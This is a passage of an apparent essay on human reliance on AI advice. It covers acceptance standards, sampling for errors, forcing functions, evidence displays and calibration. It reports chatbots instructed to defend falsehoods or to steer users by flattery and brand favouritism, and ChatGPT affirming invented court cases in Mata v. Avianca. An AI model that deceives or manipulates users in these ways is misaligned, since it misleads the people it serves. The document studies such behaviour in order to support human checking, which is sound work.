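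Students were much worse at tracking the advisor's reliability. The table shows how often they adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, unsure students | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, confident students | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, confident students | No | 38% | 48% |

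In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer to it. Without feedback, students followed an advisor that had misled them four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant. With feedback, they followed the accurate advisor much more readily than the misleading one. These students received no payment for correct answers, so feedback alone can make people more selective about a source. Shaw and Nave's third experiment could not show this, because it introduced payment and feedback together.

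After the second experiment, in which nobody received feedback, students rated how often the advisor had been wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the advisor that was always right 3.0 on average and the one that was always wrong 4.0. They had picked up something about its errors, yet in the last conversation they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been dimly aware that the advisor was unreliable, but not enough to change what they did.

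Jones and colleagues also mention another explanation. Students had resisted the bad advisor more often in the earlier conversations, where they felt sure of their answers, and may have based their ratings on those memories. They may also not have thought about how often the advisor was wrong until they were asked. A rating collected before the last conversation would be better evidence that they were already aware of its errors when they needed to be.

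In a fourth experiment, students followed a language model's advice 83 per cent of the time and human advisors' advice 65 per cent of the time. This fits the worry that vigilance learned from dealing with people works less well on machines, but it would also happen if the model's arguments were better than the people's. The chatbot in these experiments was also unusual because it was instructed to defend a falsehood at all costs, which may make it more misleading than one that errs without such instructions.

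People who can't tell whether an answer is right can also leave the question open. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to a chatbot makes them less willing to do so, even when the chatbot is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The chatbot was almost always wrong in that research, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as strong when it is usually right. A clerk who would have left a field blank might similarly fill it in because a chatbot offers a figure.

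### What people report and what logs record

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have no record of which answers were wrong, so they have asked people how they use AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Many also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into their work and overseeing the task.

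A survey like this can record only thinking that people are aware of and remember. The alert clerk would truthfully report that she gives the summaries no thought, while the deliberating clerk would report a great deal of critical thinking about how confident they sound. The survey also can't show whether the confident workers thought too little. Someone who has tested a tool and found it dependable has good reason both to be confident in it and to check it less. Even if confidence and checking are related as the workers' reports suggest, the survey doesn't show which affects the other.

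Usage logs, such as the conversations behind Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, have a different limitation, because they include only the checking that users type out. They would be more useful if someone also marked which outputs were wrong and which ones users kept. A firm could do this for its own tool by comparing a random sample of entries with the contracts.

### Rejecting advice that is right

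Research on AI advisors other than chatbots has often found that people accept too little advice, whereas the chatbot experiments might suggest that their main fault is accepting too much. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The participants included dermatologists judging skin lesions, endoscopists diagnosing growths in the colon, and laypeople judging reviews, headlines, videos and the chance that an offender would be arrested again. In most of the tasks the AI gave a verdict or a probability, and only the headline task used a chatbot.

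People disagreed with the AI in about a third of the cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The formula above gives a sensitivity of about 0.4, not far from the 0.6 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

The criterion was completely different. Berger and colleagues measure it as

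*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

which is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it. It comes to about −1.1 for Shaw and Nave's first experiment and about +0.6 for the pooled decisions here. The comparison is only rough, because Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, and had to infer some of the rates by comparing groups. But it suggests that people can be similarly poor at telling good advice from bad while erring in opposite directions.

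This reluctance made people less accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, but by choosing when to follow it, they were right in only about 52 per cent of these cases. On average, they would have done better by always accepting its answer, as the credulous clerk does. In a task that involved telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time, but they still relied on it too little.

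People who were good at a task without help also did better with AI advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how well they told right advice from wrong or how readily they took advice. Explanations from the AI did not clearly improve either overall.

The results of these studies may differ from Shaw and Nave's because people accept an answer more readily when they have asked for it. They may also differ because many of Berger's participants had already given an answer and were reluctant to change it. When the first person had wrongly disagreed with the AI, a second person who had not seen its advice chose the AI's answer 71 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people who received the advice switched to it. Part of this gap is expected, since the first person had by definition got the case wrong.

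But people who have already given an answer don't always stick to it. Jones and colleagues' students had all given an answer first too, and the unsure ones still gave way to a wrong argument most of the time. In the third experiment, the advisor changed the minds of 17 per cent of the confident students when it only stated an answer, and 42 per cent when it could discuss the question with them. Its answer to that question was always wrong, so the discussion made them worse off. The same clerk may therefore ignore a warning light on one system and give in to a chatbot that explains itself, and telling her to trust AI less would help only with the second mistake.

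## Acceptance standards that can be stated, tested and taught

Telling a clerk which outputs to accept unchecked and which to compare with their source would be more useful than telling them to "trust AI less". Each of the four clerks already follows such a rule, called an acceptance standard, even if they have never put it into words. The credulous clerk's standard is to accept everything, and the deliberating clerk's is to accept whatever sounds confident.

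A standard is open to scrutiny when people can state it, compare it with results, challenge it and revise it. Suppose the deliberating clerk writes his down. A colleague can then sort last month's summaries by how confident they sound, check them against the contracts, and show him that the confident ones contain just as many errors as the others. Writing the standard down doesn't improve it, but it lets the colleague show that it is wrong. "Use your judgment" and "check anything important" can also be written down, but they are too vague for a count of errors to disprove.

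The alert clerk opens the contract whenever a summary looks wrong to her. She can state that rule even though she can't list the cues behind her hunches. She can also record how often those contracts reveal an error and how often a random sample of the others does. From these records, her colleagues could tell her that her hunches miss, say, four errors in five, even though they can't argue with her about a particular cue. Openness to scrutiny therefore requires less than the demanding view of critical assessment, under which she would have to state her reasons for accepting each summary.

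### Habits that someone reviews

The rule-following clerk accepts summaries of standard forms without thinking about each one. Her acceptance is arguably still critical, because she compared summaries with contracts before adopting the rule and relies on a feature that she found to be associated with accuracy. If she also keeps comparing them, and would change the rule if the results changed, each acceptance is part of a process that can lead her to refuse summaries.

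People rely on tested instruments without checking every reading. A pharmacist who tests her scale with a known weight every morning doesn't test it again before each prescription. If someone asked whether she had checked the afternoon's readings, she could reasonably mention the morning's test. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* describes a related account by Ferrario, in which a user's confidence in a system is justified if it comes from an assessment process that tends to align perceived trustworthiness with actual trustworthiness. This account doesn't require the user to repeat the assessment at each use.

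One might object that only the clerk's review was critical, and that she has merely obeyed her rule ever since. It is true that her only opinion about today's summary is that it belongs to a type she tested, and this limits what the argument can establish. She has assessed summaries of standard forms as a class. If a manager asks whether she checked the summary for a particular supplier, she would have to say no, although she checked many others like it. For a very large contract, having checked similar summaries may not be enough.

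The comparison with the scale also suggests when a habit of acceptance stops being well founded. The morning's test is little evidence that the scale is accurate if someone has since dropped it, or if the load is far heavier than the test weight. The test is also useless if the pharmacist would keep using the scale after a bad result. The rule-following clerk applies her rule only to the kind of contract she tested. But she tested the tool only once, so her acceptance becomes less well founded with each month in which the developer might have replaced the model, even though she works exactly as before.

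Suppose the developer replaces the model. The new one reads handwriting well but overlooks renewal clauses, which the firm's latest standard form puts in an annex. The clerk now opens some contracts unnecessarily and enters some summaries she should have checked. She is still assessing the summaries, because her acceptance depends on what she takes to be a sign of accuracy, but that sign is no longer reliable.

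A colleague who follows the same outdated rule but checks ten random summaries a week may enter the same errors in the first week after the update. She will probably discover the problem within a month or two, whereas the clerk who only follows the rule may never do so. It would be harsh to call the colleague uncritical during that first week, because no reasonable amount of checking reveals every change immediately. The clerk and the colleague differ in what they would do if the results got worse.

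An employer can also impose the rule. Suppose a firm gives it to a new clerk, who follows it without having reviewed anything. If the firm tested the tool, told him what it found and will act on anything odd he reports, then several people share the review. Kubsch describes science as working this way. Researchers can't check everything they use, but others evaluate it too, and later checks can catch what earlier ones missed. The clerk's acceptance can rest on the office's review, though he deserves little personal credit for it.

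If the firm chose the rule only to save time, nobody has assessed the summaries the clerk enters, even if he can recite the rule. If the firm tested the tool thoroughly but forbade clerks to question the result, the rule may be a good one, but the firm won't hear from the people most likely to notice when it stops being good.

### Accepting the right outputs without good grounds

Researchers who study how people use AI often call reliance appropriate when users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* argues that reliance can meet this standard and still lack an epistemic basis. A user may accept a correct output because she examined the evidence for it, or because the interface encouraged her to defer regardless of the output's quality. A record of what she accepted doesn't show which reason applied. Under the paper's framework, reliance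 is warranted only if she has adequate grounds to rely on the output, verify it, contest it or withhold reliance.

The claim is clearly right about a single acceptance and agrees with Kubsch's standard for calibration. Someone who accepts a correct answer only because it sounds authoritative will accept the next confident-sounding answer too.

If a user accepts nearly all the correct outputs in a long series and rejects nearly all the wrong ones, she must be responding to something connected with quality, but the connection may be accidental. Suppose a tool usually summarises amended contracts wrongly, and a scanning fault makes it print those summaries in faint type. A clerk who dislikes reading faint type opens the contracts instead. Her acceptance matches correctness very well until someone repairs the scanner, and she would get full marks in a study that ended before the repair. A good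 match over many varied outputs is therefore evidence that a user responds to something relevant, but not that she would notice if it stopped being relevant.

The framework also explains why telling people to be careful may not help. In this framework, deference is uninformed when accepting is the easiest thing to do, informed when reliable signals justify it, and misinformed when misleading signals only seem to justify it. The credulous clerk's deference is uninformed, and care would improve it. The deliberating clerk already pays close attention, but to misleading signals, so his deference is misinformed.

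According to the framework, warranted reliance requires three things of the system:

- Epistemic humility means that it communicates the limits of its competence in a form users can act on, and continues to do so when they question it.
- Epistemic access means that users can inspect, question and correct the basis of an output.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice means that it doesn't discount people's knowledge or credibility because of who they are.

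A system can't make up for failing one condition by doing well on the others. ChatGPT failed the humility condition twice in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two lawyers cited court decisions that it had invented. It presented the decisions without warning, and when one lawyer asked whether they were real, it said they were. Access can fail even when a tool cites sources. Magesh and colleagues found that three legal research tools hallucinated in response to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, and in some cases the cited source was real but didn't support the claim. For injustice, the framework uses an audit by Wilson and Caliskan, who changed only the names on résumés. Three models for matching résumés to jobs favoured names associated with White people in 85.1 per cent of racial comparisons.

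These conditions seem too strict in requiring the system to communicate its own limits. More plausibly, the user needs to know the limits, whether she learns them from the system, her own tests or her employer. The purchasing office's tool gives no warning that it misreads handwriting, but the rule-following clerk found this out during her month of testing. Under these conditions, her testing can't take the place of a warning. Yet a pharmacist who knows a scale's accurate range can rely on it with good reason, even if the scale gives no warning when that range is exceeded.

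The injustice condition also combines two complaints, that an output is unreliable and that a tool treats people unfairly. A ranking that depends on applicants' names is poor evidence of merit, so a recruiter has weak grounds for trusting it. But if a tool treats another user unfairly, a clerk may have reason to object to the tool without having reason to doubt the summary on her screen. The framework offers no validated way to measure any of the three conditions, and leaves people in each setting to decide how much of each is enough.

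### A written standard for the contract summaries

The purchasing office could turn the rule-following clerk's habit into a written standard such as this:

- **What passes unchecked.** Clerks may enter summaries of unamended standard forms worth less than £20,000 without opening the contract.
- **What clerks always compare.** For larger contracts on standard forms, they compare the cancellation fee and the renewal date with the contract. If a contract has handwritten amendments or isn't on a standard form, they compare every field.
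- **How many the office samples.** Each month, someone who did not enter them compares 50 randomly chosen summaries that passed unchecked with their contracts.
- **What triggers revision.** If two or more of the 50 contain an error, clerks open every contract until the office has found the cause and revised the standard. A new version of the tool or of a standard form triggers an extra sample.

To "compare" the fee with the contract, a clerk has to read the contract itself. Seeing that the summary cites clause 14 isn't enough, because clause 14 may say something else, as the real but irrelevant sources in the legal research tools did. Asking the tool whether it is sure isn't enough either, and the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* made that mistake. If the summary lists no cancellation fee, she still has to check the contract for one, since the tool may have missed it.

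The value limit and the choice of fields follow from the rule that a check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. The sample is used to estimate how common errors are among the summaries that nobody checks. Sampling alone would not protect the firm from rare but expensive errors. If one renewal date in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including a wrong one.

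A sample of 50 is less informative than it may seem. If a share *p* of the summaries are wrong and the office samples *n* of them, the probability that it finds no error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the chance that a monthly sample of 50 contains no errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The office should therefore keep a running total as well as judging each month separately. Four clean samples in a row would give the 200 clean checks that the earlier example called for.

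The number of errors that triggers a revision also matters. The table shows how often a monthly sample of 50 would trigger one under three possible rules.

| True error rate | Revise after one error | Revise after two errors | Revise after three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% | 46% |
| 10% | 99% | 97% | 89% |

If one error triggered a suspension, the office would suspend its standard in about two months out of five even if the tool was wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If it took three errors, the office would miss a rise to 5 per cent in the first month more often than not. If it took two, the office would catch that rise within two months about 92 per cent of the time, and would suspend the standard needlessly about once a year while the error rate stayed at 1 per cent. The sampling takes two and a half hours a month at 3 minutes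 per comparison.

People can also follow a written standard without thinking about its purpose. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, discuss this objection to the checklist they use to teach people to identify ethical problems in AI projects. Critics worry that people will treat a completed checklist as proof that they have met the requirements behind it. In the three-hour sessions, groups of up to seven therefore decide together which problems are the most serious, then explain their choices to the other groups. The clerks could discuss the errors from each monthly sample in the same way, and ask whether each error was a one-off or the first of a new type. Prégent and Grinbaum assume that discussion prevents box-ticking, but they don't test this.

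### Training with failures

Warning people that a system can fail seems to work less well than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied this with 24 participants in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, and participants could check its diagnosis against the readings. Those who had seen rare failures of the aid during training later verified its advice significantly more than the others, though the training did not eliminate complacency. People who verified less were also more likely to follow a false recommendation.

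Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained people on a different failure, in which the aid raises no alarm although something is wrong. Everyone was told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, but only half experienced two missed alarms in training. In the later test, 80 per cent of those who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the aid missed, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had experienced such failures. For the next fault the aid missed, the figures were 22.2 and 18.2 per cent. The warned group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from training. The advantage of training is that people can overlook their first failure where it does no harm.

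The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of participants followed it, with almost equal numbers in each group. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which people who had seen false diagnoses verified later diagnoses more thoroughly but looked at the readings no more often while the aid was silent. The groups were small, with 23 people in all in the study of missed alarms, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that clerks need practice with both kinds of error, because seeing summaries with wrong fees won't prepare them for a summary that leaves out a penalty clause.

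*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with the same simulation, in which the researchers told all 88 participants to verify every diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave everyone a false diagnosis at the end, 4.5 per cent of this half followed it, compared with 20.4 per cent of the others. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Among participants who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early failure verified more thoroughly throughout, calling up 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the rest. However, two hours is short compared with the months over which a clerk's readiness might fade.

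Eleven people followed the false diagnosis at the end, and five of them had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, four of the five seem to have called up the readings with little or no awareness of what they were looking at. Clerks who are required to open the contract could also look at it without taking it in. The office could reduce this risk by having clerks write down the fee in the contract before they look at the summary's figure.

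*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with his experiments, in which experience of failures made some errors rarer but did not eliminate them.

Evidence about general training in AI use is weaker. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about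 70 per cent of participants consulted the model.

The physicians who received faulty recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

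Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to faulty advice, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. The trial also had no group working without the model, so the 14-point difference between the groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. The trial's registration, Akhtar's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), treats a larger difference as a sign of stronger automation bias. But physicians who relied on the model only as much as its usual accuracy justified would also do better when its advice was right.

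A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see a newer model's recommendations with or without cues about their accuracy. The cues included a rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Trained physicians therefore still had room to improve, and telling them which recommendations to doubt accounted for some of the improvement.

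### Support that a teacher withdraws

Kubsch proposes to train students to check AI outputs without such cues. They would work with an AI whose answers contain planted errors, as in his proposed test of whether students heed their doubts. Students are responsible for evaluating the answers from the first day. Initially, the teacher demonstrates how to evaluate an answer, prompts students to check and points out claims that deserve a second look. The teacher gradually withdraws this help as students begin to check unprompted.

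Kubsch distinguishes his proposal from cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make users think before they can accept an AI output. These steps stop protecting users who move to a system without them, whereas he wants students to keep the habit of checking in whatever system they use. He would also vary the help, giving more prompts to students who are easily impressed by fluent prose. Other students may already distrust anything that sounds scientific, sometimes because science has harmed their community. Kubsch thinks they should learn what would justify trust rather than be trained out of their suspicion.

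The teacher could score both the planted errors students catch and the sound answers they challenge needlessly, to distinguish better judgment from suspicion. A student who accepts a planted error may later repeat it in her own explanations, which would show that she has learned it.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and Kubsch acknowledges that it is unclear whether the habit would last once the help stopped. The Berlin experiments give some reason to doubt it, because training on one function of an aid did not make people check another function of the same aid. Students might also realise that the teacher grades them on checking, and check only in class. An office could adapt the proposal by using the supervisor's planted summaries for training as well as testing. He would at first tell the clerk which batches contained them, and later stop telling her. He would remove any she missed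 before anyone relied on them. The important result would be how many she still caught several months later.

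## Interfaces and answers that support checking

A supervisor can train clerks on one tool, but they will later use others he has never seen. Designers have therefore tried to build support for checking into the tools themselves. Some interfaces make users think before they can accept an output, and others show them evidence, questions or reasons for doubt. Developers also try to train models to sound unsure when their answers are likely to be wrong.

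A design can make people accept fewer wrong outputs by helping them tell right from wrong or by making them stricter about all outputs. Suppose the clerks accept 95 per cent of right summaries and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If a new interface lowers the second figure to 40 per cent and leaves the first unchanged, their sensitivity rises from about 1.4 to 1.9. If another interface only makes them stricter, they accept 40 per cent of wrong summaries and 87 per cent of right ones, and their sensitivity stays at 1.4. Counting only the wrong outputs people accept would not distinguish the two interfaces.

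A design can also improve decisions without showing anyone the standard behind those decisions. If a pop-up window leads clerks to open more contracts, they may still not know which summaries they would have entered unchecked without it, or why.

### Making users think before they accept

Medicine and aviation used forcing steps before designers applied them to AI advice. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three cognitive forcing functions with the simpler approach of showing an explanation beside the AI's recommendation. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), one function required users to decide before seeing the recommendation, so that it could not anchor their judgment. Another let users choose whether to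 engage with the step, because people tend to resist advice forced on them.

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. They mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the functions that worked best. But the drop in over-reliance could mean either that participants became more discerning or that they became warier of everything the AI recommended.

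*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, better separates sensitivity to whether advice is right from a general reluctance to take it. Some participants judged a teaching scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. Judging first helped mostly when the recommendation was wrong. When it was right, both groups did better than people working without AI. This suggests that those who judged first were still taking some advice, so the benefit looks like an improvement in sensitivity.

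It is less clear that these teachers assessed the recommendation. The researchers suggest that a first judgment may give people something to compare the recommendation with, but they consider it equally possible that people just stick to their first answer. Doing so can lead people to reject correct advice. In the decisions that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who initially disagreed with a correct AI answer switched to it only about a third of the time.

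Deciding before seeing the tool's answer helps people learn what standard they use for accepting the tool's answers, because it leaves a record of their own answer, the tool's answer and their final choice. After a few hundred cases, the record might show that a clerk abandons her own figure whenever the tool's summary cites a clause number. She could then check whether summaries that cite clause numbers are more accurate.

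Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer outputs. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the plan contained an error, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed an exercise, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group chose a step in the plan and identified the assumptions behind it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

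According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, no exercise significantly changed how often people missed errors compared with the control condition. The only significant difference was that people who identified assumptions missed fewer errors than people who imagined a step failing. The assumptions group also rejected sound work least often. Fewer mistakes of both kinds would indicate better sensitivity, but the group's advantage over the control group could be due to chance.

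A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, people who did the assumptions exercise had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. In the unadjusted figures, the assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by the group that did both exercises, the control group and the group that imagined a failure. The adjusted figures reverse this order, and they also reverse which tasks were difficult. This would happen if the analysis had accidentally counted accurate feedback as inaccurate. In that case it would support the abstract, but the published results don't show whether that happened.

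The assumptions exercise reveals something about the plan, but it does not directly show what the user requires of a plan. In a separate set of interviews, one participant did not know how to begin checking a draft. The exercise led the participant back to a step in the plan that relied on information missing from the source material. A user could also check the next plan against the acceptance standard "The plan may use only what is in the source", but participants were not asked to state it. GPT-4o had also written the assumptions that participants could choose from, although they could enter their own.

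Three forcing functions tested in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants' judgments of how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. They were particularly ineffective for people low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's errors had less effect on people who enjoyed thinking, so forcing functions may help people most when they are already less susceptible to AI errors.

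Another possible reason for the failure is that a pause gives people time but no evidence. A clerk who has to wait 30 seconds before entering a plausible fee can't use that time to check it unless she has the contract.

### Explanations and evidence

An AI system's explanations have often just made people trust it more, though researchers hoped they would help users notice its mistakes. Five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, help explain the mixed results. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise them, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. In another study they cite, showing people part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on incorrect answers compared with giving no explanation, and showing the complete solution reduced it further.

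In the earlier calculation, an uncaught error wasted 200 minutes, so a 3-minute check that caught everything was worthwhile only at error rates above 1.5 per cent. If the tool links each figure to its source passage, so that a comparison takes half a minute, the check becomes worthwhile at error rates above 0.25 per cent, or one summary in 400.

A paragraph explaining why the fee is plausible would not have this effect, because the clerk would still have to open the contract and would have one more output to assess. Links have a weakness too, since they make errors of commission easier to find than errors of omission. If the clerk follows a link to clause 14, she can see that the tool misread that clause, but not that it overlooked a penalty in clause 20.

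In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed each of 208 participants eight claims that an AI system had judged true or false. Half of the system's verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third no explanation.

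| Explanation shown | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The groups had almost identical sensitivities, calculated from the reported rates, and the small differences in their criterion, or how readily they used the verdicts, were not significant. Explanations did, however, reduce the share of participants who opened every document, from 83 per cent in the group without explanations to 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups.

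A sensitivity of about 1 is higher than Shaw and Nave found among people working under ordinary conditions. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let participants evaluate the AI successfully, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without it. The tasks in the two studies also differed, since Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research, while Shaw and Nave's had to give their own answer.

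People also have to look at the evidence. In earlier studies, they followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. In this study, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Having the documents on the same page and being paid to judge just eight claims probably both helped. Easy access to evidence is more likely to reduce weak automation bias than strong automation bias, since people with strong bias have already seen the evidence.

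The experiment also revealed some of the participants' acceptance standards, because they reported what each decision depended on and later described how they had decided. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of reliability, and many found statistics convincing. One wrote that they sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the page showed whether a source was respectable. Once someone has written down a standard like this, another person can test whether documents full of figures are more often right. Asking people for their reasons reveals only the ones they are aware of, so we would learn little this way about the alert clerk's cues.

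### Questions and reasons for doubt

A reflection machine questions the user about a recommendation before she acts on it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one that Haselager and colleagues (2024) proposed for medicine. It would ask a doctor why the system made its recommendation, whether another interpretation is possible and which facts about the patient the system may have overlooked. In the purchasing office, a reflection machine might ask, "The summary lists no penalty. Where would you expect to find one in this contract?"

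Users who rely too much on the first system might also rely too much on the second. Jovchevski and colleagues think the danger is smaller because a reflection machine asks questions instead of stating facts, which gives users less to defer to. But questions also direct attention. If the machine asks about penalties every day and never about renewal dates, a clerk may conclude that those are fine, much as a pilot takes the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.

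Jovchevski and colleagues argue for reflection machines but do not test them. The nearest evidence concerns a simpler design. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Danry and colleagues (2023) had an AI present its assessment of an argument as a question, and people then distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones better than when the AI explained its assessment or gave no feedback. Because the AI had already assessed the argument, this result does not show that a doctor would benefit from general questions about a recommendation that nobody has checked.

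A reflection machine could help reveal users' acceptance standards if it asked them why they were accepting an output and kept their answers. The deliberating clerk, for example, would repeatedly answer "it sounds confident". The answers need testing, because people may give a respectable reason that played no part in their decision. If a clerk says she checks large contracts more carefully, the office can see whether she opens them more often.

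Defeater displays give users a specific reason for doubt. In a framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, a rebutting defeater might show a doctor laboratory values that fit a different diagnosis from the one the system recommends. An undercutting defeater might warn her that the imaging data were unreliable.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) suggests warning users when a case differs greatly from the system's training data, since AI systems are generally less reliable on such cases. The paper's other example is NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. Its data can include painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. A second system could point out prescriptions from vets, giving the doctor a reason to disregard that part of the evidence.

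The purchasing office's tool could similarly warn of handwriting on a contract, or of a fee larger than the contract's value. But a display can warn only of signs that its designers anticipated. If the tool takes a plausible fee from another supplier's standard form, neither warning would appear. Only comparing the supplier's name with the name on the source document would catch the error.

Buijsman and colleagues expect defeater displays to help people decide when to examine an output more critically, but say that empirical evidence is "still wanting". Two experiments come close to testing such displays. In the trial with AI-trained physicians, cues about the accuracy of each recommendation raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 points. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings about manipulation, with 30 people per group. Participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that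 sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. In some groups, a second model monitored the conversation and an animated dog displayed that model's warnings.

Without any help, participants followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. Warnings that appeared during the conversation and needed no reply lowered this to 53.7 per cent. When participants also had to write a response, they followed 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of those rates. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance.

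The researchers counted only responses to steered recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings made people better judges or merely more resistant to the chatbot. Participants could also flag manipulation, but 80 per cent never did, and those who received the effective warnings did not report greater awareness of it. Perhaps a warning can change what people do without making them better at recognising manipulation for themselves, but the groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in recognition.

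Unlike most of the other designs, a defeater display requires its designers to write down a standard, because they have to specify when a warning will appear. The office can test that standard by comparing the number of errors in summaries with and without a warning. The warnings the clerk dismisses reveal her own standard. If she always dismisses the one about handwriting, her supervisor can ask her why and check her reason against the contracts.

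### Stated confidence that tracks accuracy

People already treat confident wording as a sign that a speaker is right, but a language model's confidence is often what Maynard calls an honest non-signal. If developers could make a model's wording reflect how likely its answer is to be right, this habit of trusting confident wording would become useful again, and users would not have to learn a new check or take an extra step.

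*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to protect users' ability to reach their own conclusions, including by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may still share its views and say when a claim is false.

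These two aims can conflict. If Claude's confidence reliably indicated accuracy, users would have good reason to accept its confident answers without thinking further. They would rely on Claude more, but also more reasonably.

Anthropic itself says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, so the document is evidence of what the company is aiming for and not of what users get. To find out whether a model's confidence is informative, someone has to sort its answers by stated confidence and count the errors. A model is calibrated if

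P(answer is right | stated confidence is *c*) = *c*

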